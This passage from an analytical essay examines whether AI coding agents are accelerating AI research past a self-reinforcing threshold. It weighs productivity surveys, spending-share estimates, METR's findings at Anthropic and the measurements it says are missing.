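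The gain from the latest improvements matters most now, and an average since the launch of coding agents gives too much weight to the early ones. Between the survey for Mythos Preview and the polls in October, reported productivity rose from 4-fold to 12-fold. If capability rose by fewer than about seven points over the same period, each point added more than 15% to productivity, enough to pass the threshold. But the 4-fold figure came from a survey whose exact question is unknown and the 12-fold figure from emoji votes, so they are not comparable enough to show that the threshold was passed, and are at most a reason to measure the recent gains properly.

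Spending is another way to estimate the same link. If a company divides its budget efficiently, the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers shows how much they contribute. Cunningham and colleagues multiply this share by γ, the exponent that converts capability into extra copies. Even with γ at 0.3, the top of their range, reaching 15% per point would require a spending share of about half. With γ at 0.15, the bottom of the range, the loop would fall just short of the threshold even if the company spent its whole research budget on AI labour.

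By the same formula, the 9% estimate implies that 29% to 58% of research spending went to AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues think the actual share is probably still small compared with spending on people and experiments. Either the self-reported fourfold gain is too high, or γ is higher than they assume, or companies have been spending far less on AI labour than would be worthwhile. OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that the last explanation is at least partly right, because a company already using about the right number of coding agents would be unlikely to expand their use so quickly.

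### Why a doubling does not settle it

Progress at Anthropic could double even if the loop were well below the threshold. Take the original estimate of 0.56. A 1% gain in software from human work and additional chips makes the AI researchers more productive, which leads to another 0.56% gain. That gain leads to a further 0.32%, then 0.18%, and so on. The total is

1 ÷ (1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3.

Software would therefore eventually improve about 2.3 times as fast as it would without the feedback, if the number of researchers and the supply of compute kept growing at their old rates. Growth in training compute would add to this speedup, because it also makes the AI researchers more capable. A loop of this strength would produce roughly the doubling that METR estimates.

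With a loop strength of 0.56, progress would settle at its new, faster rate, and would slow down if hiring and chip purchases stopped growing. With a loop strength above 1, progress would keep getting faster. Cotra finds that a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds leads to superintelligence within a year. A single estimate of the speedup can't distinguish between the two cases, so a series of assessments like METR's would be far more informative.

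The evidence on obstacles is also incomplete. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the details, and a bottleneck may be hard to see before it slows research.

### The missing measurements

Some of the most useful figures are companies' internal estimates of algorithmic progress since 2024, which would help to replace the assumed value of 1 for the return to research. METR saw such estimates at Anthropic but couldn't publish them. Outsiders can't easily calculate their own, because companies have disclosed little about how much compute they have used to train models since 2024.

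There is also no public breakdown of research spending into people, experiments and AI inference. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on inference. Data on how each part has grown would make it possible to test Tadepalli's explanation and interpret OpenAI's 100-fold figure, and would help to measure the return to research. The breakdown should separate researchers from other employees, since many employees do no research.

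Companies could also record how many of their technical advances came from AI and what kinds of advances these were, since gains confined to a few tasks could be short-lived. Tests of agents working without human help on real training problems would be more informative than scores on benchmark questions. Public records can partly substitute for company data. METR has looked for an acceleration in discoveries in mathematics, algorithms and computer security. It has also examined a public contest to train a small language model quickly, sorting the improvements into those made by people and those made by agents. But companies may keep their most valuable discoveries secret.

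The hardest quantity to measure is how much research effort one more point of capability adds. Comparing people with and without AI measures the total benefit of AI rather than the benefit of a better model. A company could instead give randomly chosen research teams either its newest model or the previous one, with the same compute for experiments, and compare what they achieve over several months. This would slow the company's progress somewhat, since half of the teams would be working with the weaker model.
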